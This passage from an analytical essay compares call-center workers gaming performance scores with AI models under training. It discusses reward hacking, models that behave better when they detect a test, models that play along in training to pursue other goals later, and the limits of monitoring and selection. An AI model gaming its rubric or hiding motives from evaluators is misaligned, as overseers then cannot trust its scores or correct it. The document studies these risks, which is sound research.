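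The size of the shortfall depends on λ. Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, the score rewards one of them at its true value (w = r = 1), and quality on each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it.

| λ | Effort on the unscored task | Total quality, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 77% |

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation, but in this example the inevitable loss could be a tenth of a percent, too small to notice. The proof also compares the trained model with an ideal rather than with the model before training, so training might improve the model at both tasks and still leave it short of the ideal.

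The proof therefore supports the claim that the effect doesn't depend on traits peculiar to people, but it gives no reason to expect the effect to be large. To estimate λ, researchers would have to compare a model's behavior with and without evaluation, which is difficult if the model can detect a test.

### How much the call-center studies can support

Much of the research on call centers consists of interviews, surveys and observation at a few sites. Whalen, Whalen and Henderson (2002), in *Improvisational choreography in teleservice work*, complained that writing on call centers was overwhelmingly "about rather than of the work". Researchers discussed surveillance and management at length, but rarely examined what a worker does during a call.

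Whalen and colleagues videotaped sales staff who took orders for office supplies. Their article draws on five workers and examines one ten-minute call, in which a school employee asks for prices but has only a contract number, which the salesperson can't use. The salesperson switches to a generic customer number without a pause and quotes prices and volume discounts. The call sounds routine to the caller, which the researchers attribute to constant improvisation with software, paper documents and the timing of speech. Staff had also placed documents where they could read them at a glance.

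That is evidence for the first premise, because a rater with only the recording would hear a competent call and miss most of the skill behind it. But it also weakens some of the older research, because a study can't convincingly show that scoring displaced good work without describing that work in detail. The workplace Whalen and colleagues studied had no rigid limit on talk time, so it can't represent call centers where talk time matters more.

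Their complaint applies less well to Woodcock and Hastings, who saw the work up close, and it doesn't apply to the experiments with the Chicago callers and the fundraising company. The case for applying evidence about workers to AI models should rest mostly on those experiments, with the observational studies as examples of what can happen.

### No wages, fatigue or colleagues

Economists have a much larger literature on principals and agents, which covers cases where a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent whose interests differ and whose work is hard to observe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used this literature to argue against the AI researcher Paul Christiano's fear that automated systems would game every standard and gain influence until people lost control. Hanson thinks anyone who expects AI agents to differ radically from the agents in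 this literature has to argue for that.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, looked for research that could settle the question and found little. Small changes to a principal-agent model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions. Hardly any of these models have an agent more capable than the principal. After searching and asking several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most of the models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows everything the agent could do.

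Hanson replied in the comments that people have made this complaint about economic theory thousands of times and could make it about any theory in any field. That reply is too dismissive, because Carlier and Davidson were mainly discussing how much an agent can extract from a principal, and that amount does depend on the details.

But the argument from call centers requires only that behavior shifts toward whatever earns credit, which depends little on wages. Carlier and Davidson themselves think that replacing wages with another resource, such as computing power, probably wouldn't change the models much. A reward in training isn't a resource that the AI keeps, but it still makes the behavior that earned it more common.

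Their point about what the principal knows is harder to answer. Call-center managers have seen needless transfers and false records before, so they can write rules against them. An AI developer may never have imagined the trick that a model finds. The developer can therefore use evidence from workers to decide where to look for gaming, such as items that a rater checks superficially, but not to predict what form it will take.

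*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) still defends the comparison. It argues that AI agents create the two conditions economists study, because they know things their users don't and can have goals of their own. It also finds that the economics of incentives already defines some new terms for AI deception, such as "covert subversion". This is a good reason for AI researchers to read economics, but shared definitions don't establish that AI agents will behave like human agents.

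### A call center staffed by copies

AI models' lack of colleagues matters more than their lack of wages. Suppose a call center replaces 100 different workers with 100 copies of one worker.

Perhaps 5 of the 100 original staff invent 10 pledges a week each, for a total of 50. If the company instead uses 100 copies of one of them, picked at random, there is a 95% chance that no copy invents pledges and a 5% chance that they all do, for a total of 1,000 a week. The expected number is still 50, but the company faces a small risk of a disaster instead of a steady nuisance.

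Some ways of catching cheats would not work on copies of the same AI model. Managers often notice a worker whose transfers or talk time differ from everyone else's, but the copies' figures would all look the same. There would also be no honest colleague to complain. The workers in Woodcock's call center had to signal to one another to avoid work in the same way, but copies could do so without signaling.

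Other problems are easier with AI models. A manager can learn little about one worker from four rated calls, but four from each of 100 copies of a model give 400 calls by what is effectively the same worker. If the company finds a fault in one copy, it knows to look for it in the others, and a single correction can fix them all.

A developer whose model serves millions of people is in roughly this position, except that the copies don't always act alike, because conversations differ and the model's replies vary. Carlier and Davidson suggest that easy copying could limit how much AI agents get away with, because it increases competition. That works only between models with different faults, since replacing one copy of a model with another leaves the same weakness in place.

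### Deciding to change and being changed

A worker reads a scorecard and decides how to respond, whereas training changes the model itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into a model and shouldn't be thought of as the model's goal. On this view, training that rewards picking up trash strengthens whatever in the model led it to notice trash and pick it up.

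This objection is right about the mechanism, but the premise requires only that training push behavior toward what earns credit, which it does whether or not the model wants points. A call center could produce the same effect in workers who had never heard of the scorecard if it could somehow strengthen whichever habits had scored well that day.

This difference in mechanism affects how gaming starts and whether it lasts. A worker can start gaming on the first morning, after reading the scoring checklist once, while a model first has to find the trick by chance. A model keeps its habits until someone retrains it, but a worker who is paid to follow a script may drop it when the bonus ends. Training can also weaken the pattern in a model that opposed cheating, whereas a worker's dislike of cheating can survive years of temptation.

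Evasion is also harder to predict in AI models than in workers. Workers evade because managers listen to only some calls. In training, the scorer usually sees every response, so training doesn't reward the model for behaving worse when unobserved, but it also doesn't correct behavior in situations it never tests. A model will behave better under observation only if its good behavior becomes tied to something that distinguishes training or tests from ordinary use.

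Whether that happens may depend on why the model does well in training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, expect training to strengthen any motive that produces high-scoring behavior. The resulting model might seek reward for its own sake, play along so that it can pursue some other goal later, or have a mix of narrower motives that together happen to score well.

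Three workers might end every call with the same empty phrase and get identical scores. One wants the bonus, one wants a promotion to a job where nobody monitors calls, and one says it out of habit. If the company stops rewarding the phrase, the first worker drops it and the third keeps saying it, while the second may change completely, but only after being promoted.

Seeing a model game its rubric therefore doesn't show how it will act elsewhere. A follow-up paper, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in use. It also concedes that the approach leaves out how a model's motives might change if it reflects on them. Workers reflect on what they are doing, and some conclude that a rule is unfair, but nobody knows how far models will do the same.

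### Whether good habits survive

Developers don't train only on scores. A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's essay cites Anthropic's character training, in which a model writes examples for its own training and learns from documents about itself, and OpenAI's teaching of a written specification of how models should behave. The commenter doubts that a theory about reward describes this kind of training well, and considers such training the most promising approach available. The reply was that much alignment training does use reinforcement learning, and that the rest still selects some patterns over others.

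In Wang and Huang's terms, good character means a small λ, and the earlier table shows how much that could help. They also prove that good character helps most when the score leaves a lot out, because the model then has no other reason to do the unscored work. This supports the objection. An employer with a poor scorecard is likewise better off hiring conscientious people.

But λ might not stay small. If training on a flawed score rewards a model for acting against its character, the training may change that character. In the experiments with planted judge biases, some habits that clashed with the rubric still appeared eventually, and Khursheed and colleagues' models broke rules they had been trained to follow. Good habits seem to delay gaming, but nobody has shown that they prevent it under prolonged training.

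If a model responds to scoring as workers do, its developer can undo the damage by going back to a saved version, changing the rubric and training again. An employer can coach or dismiss a worker, but can't restore the person who started the job. This doesn't refute the argument, because the developer would be retraining to correct the predicted response. But a response that lasts for years in a call center might last only weeks in a model.

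The developer first has to notice the problem, using some measure other than the score, and one fix may not be enough. Wang and Huang write that fixing one kind of gaming tends to bring out another kind that nobody was monitoring, though this is their impression and not something they measured.

### Monitoring without training

The third premise mostly fails if a developer only monitors a model, because the scores then don't change the model. Evidence from call centers that tie scores to bonuses or discipline is then a weaker guide. Monitored workers can always react to being scored, but a model whose instructions don't mention a monitor can't, unless it guesses that there is one.

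Some pressure returns if the developer uses the scores to choose among models. Suppose a developer builds ten candidates without training on the scorer, then releases the one the scorer rates highest. Assume each candidate's score is its real conduct plus the amount by which the scorer overrates it, and that these two parts are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the winner will score 4.4 points above the typical candidate, with half of that gap coming from better conduct and half from overrating.

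Choosing from 100 candidates instead of ten would raise the overrating only from 2.2 points to 3.5. Selection has a weak effect because it can only pick among faults that some candidate already has, whereas training builds new habits through a huge number of small corrections.

The pressure adds up over repeated rounds. If the developer started each new set of ten from the last winner, and each set varied as much as the first, five rounds would add about 11 points of overrating. In practice, according to *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, overfitting is still much less of a problem with this kind of search than with training. Mallen and Shlegeris count repeated testing as part of what selects a model's motives. A call center that paid no bonuses but dismissed its lowest scorers every year would apply the same slow pressure, even if no worker changed their behavior.

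### What each response depends on

The argument supports some comparisons between workers and models much better than others. The table lists what each response needs and how models differ.

| Response | What it rests on | What differs in models |
|---|---|---|
| Metric fixation | The score has gaps and something pushes it up (all three premises). | Models have no fixed shift to divide, but many of their choices exclude each other. The habit lasts after the reward stops. |
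| Gaming | All three premises, plus a scorer that gives undeserved credit. | A model needs no intention to cheat, but must first produce the trick by chance. Every copy then has it. |
| Showing unfelt emotion | For the display, all three premises. For the mismatch, a feeling or internal state that differs from it. | Training can reward a warm tone whether or not any internal state goes with it. |
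| Exhaustion and stress | Human traits, so the premises about pressure don't cover it. | Models don't tire, and nobody knows whether anything can harm them. |
| Evasion | All three premises, plus a way to tell when the scorer is looking. | The scorer sees nearly everything in training, so the response depends on whether the model links good behavior to signs of a test. |
| Misconduct outside the scored task | In people, probably resentment or a weaker sense of responsibility. | The known cases follow rewarded cheating and seem to depend on what the model associates with it. |
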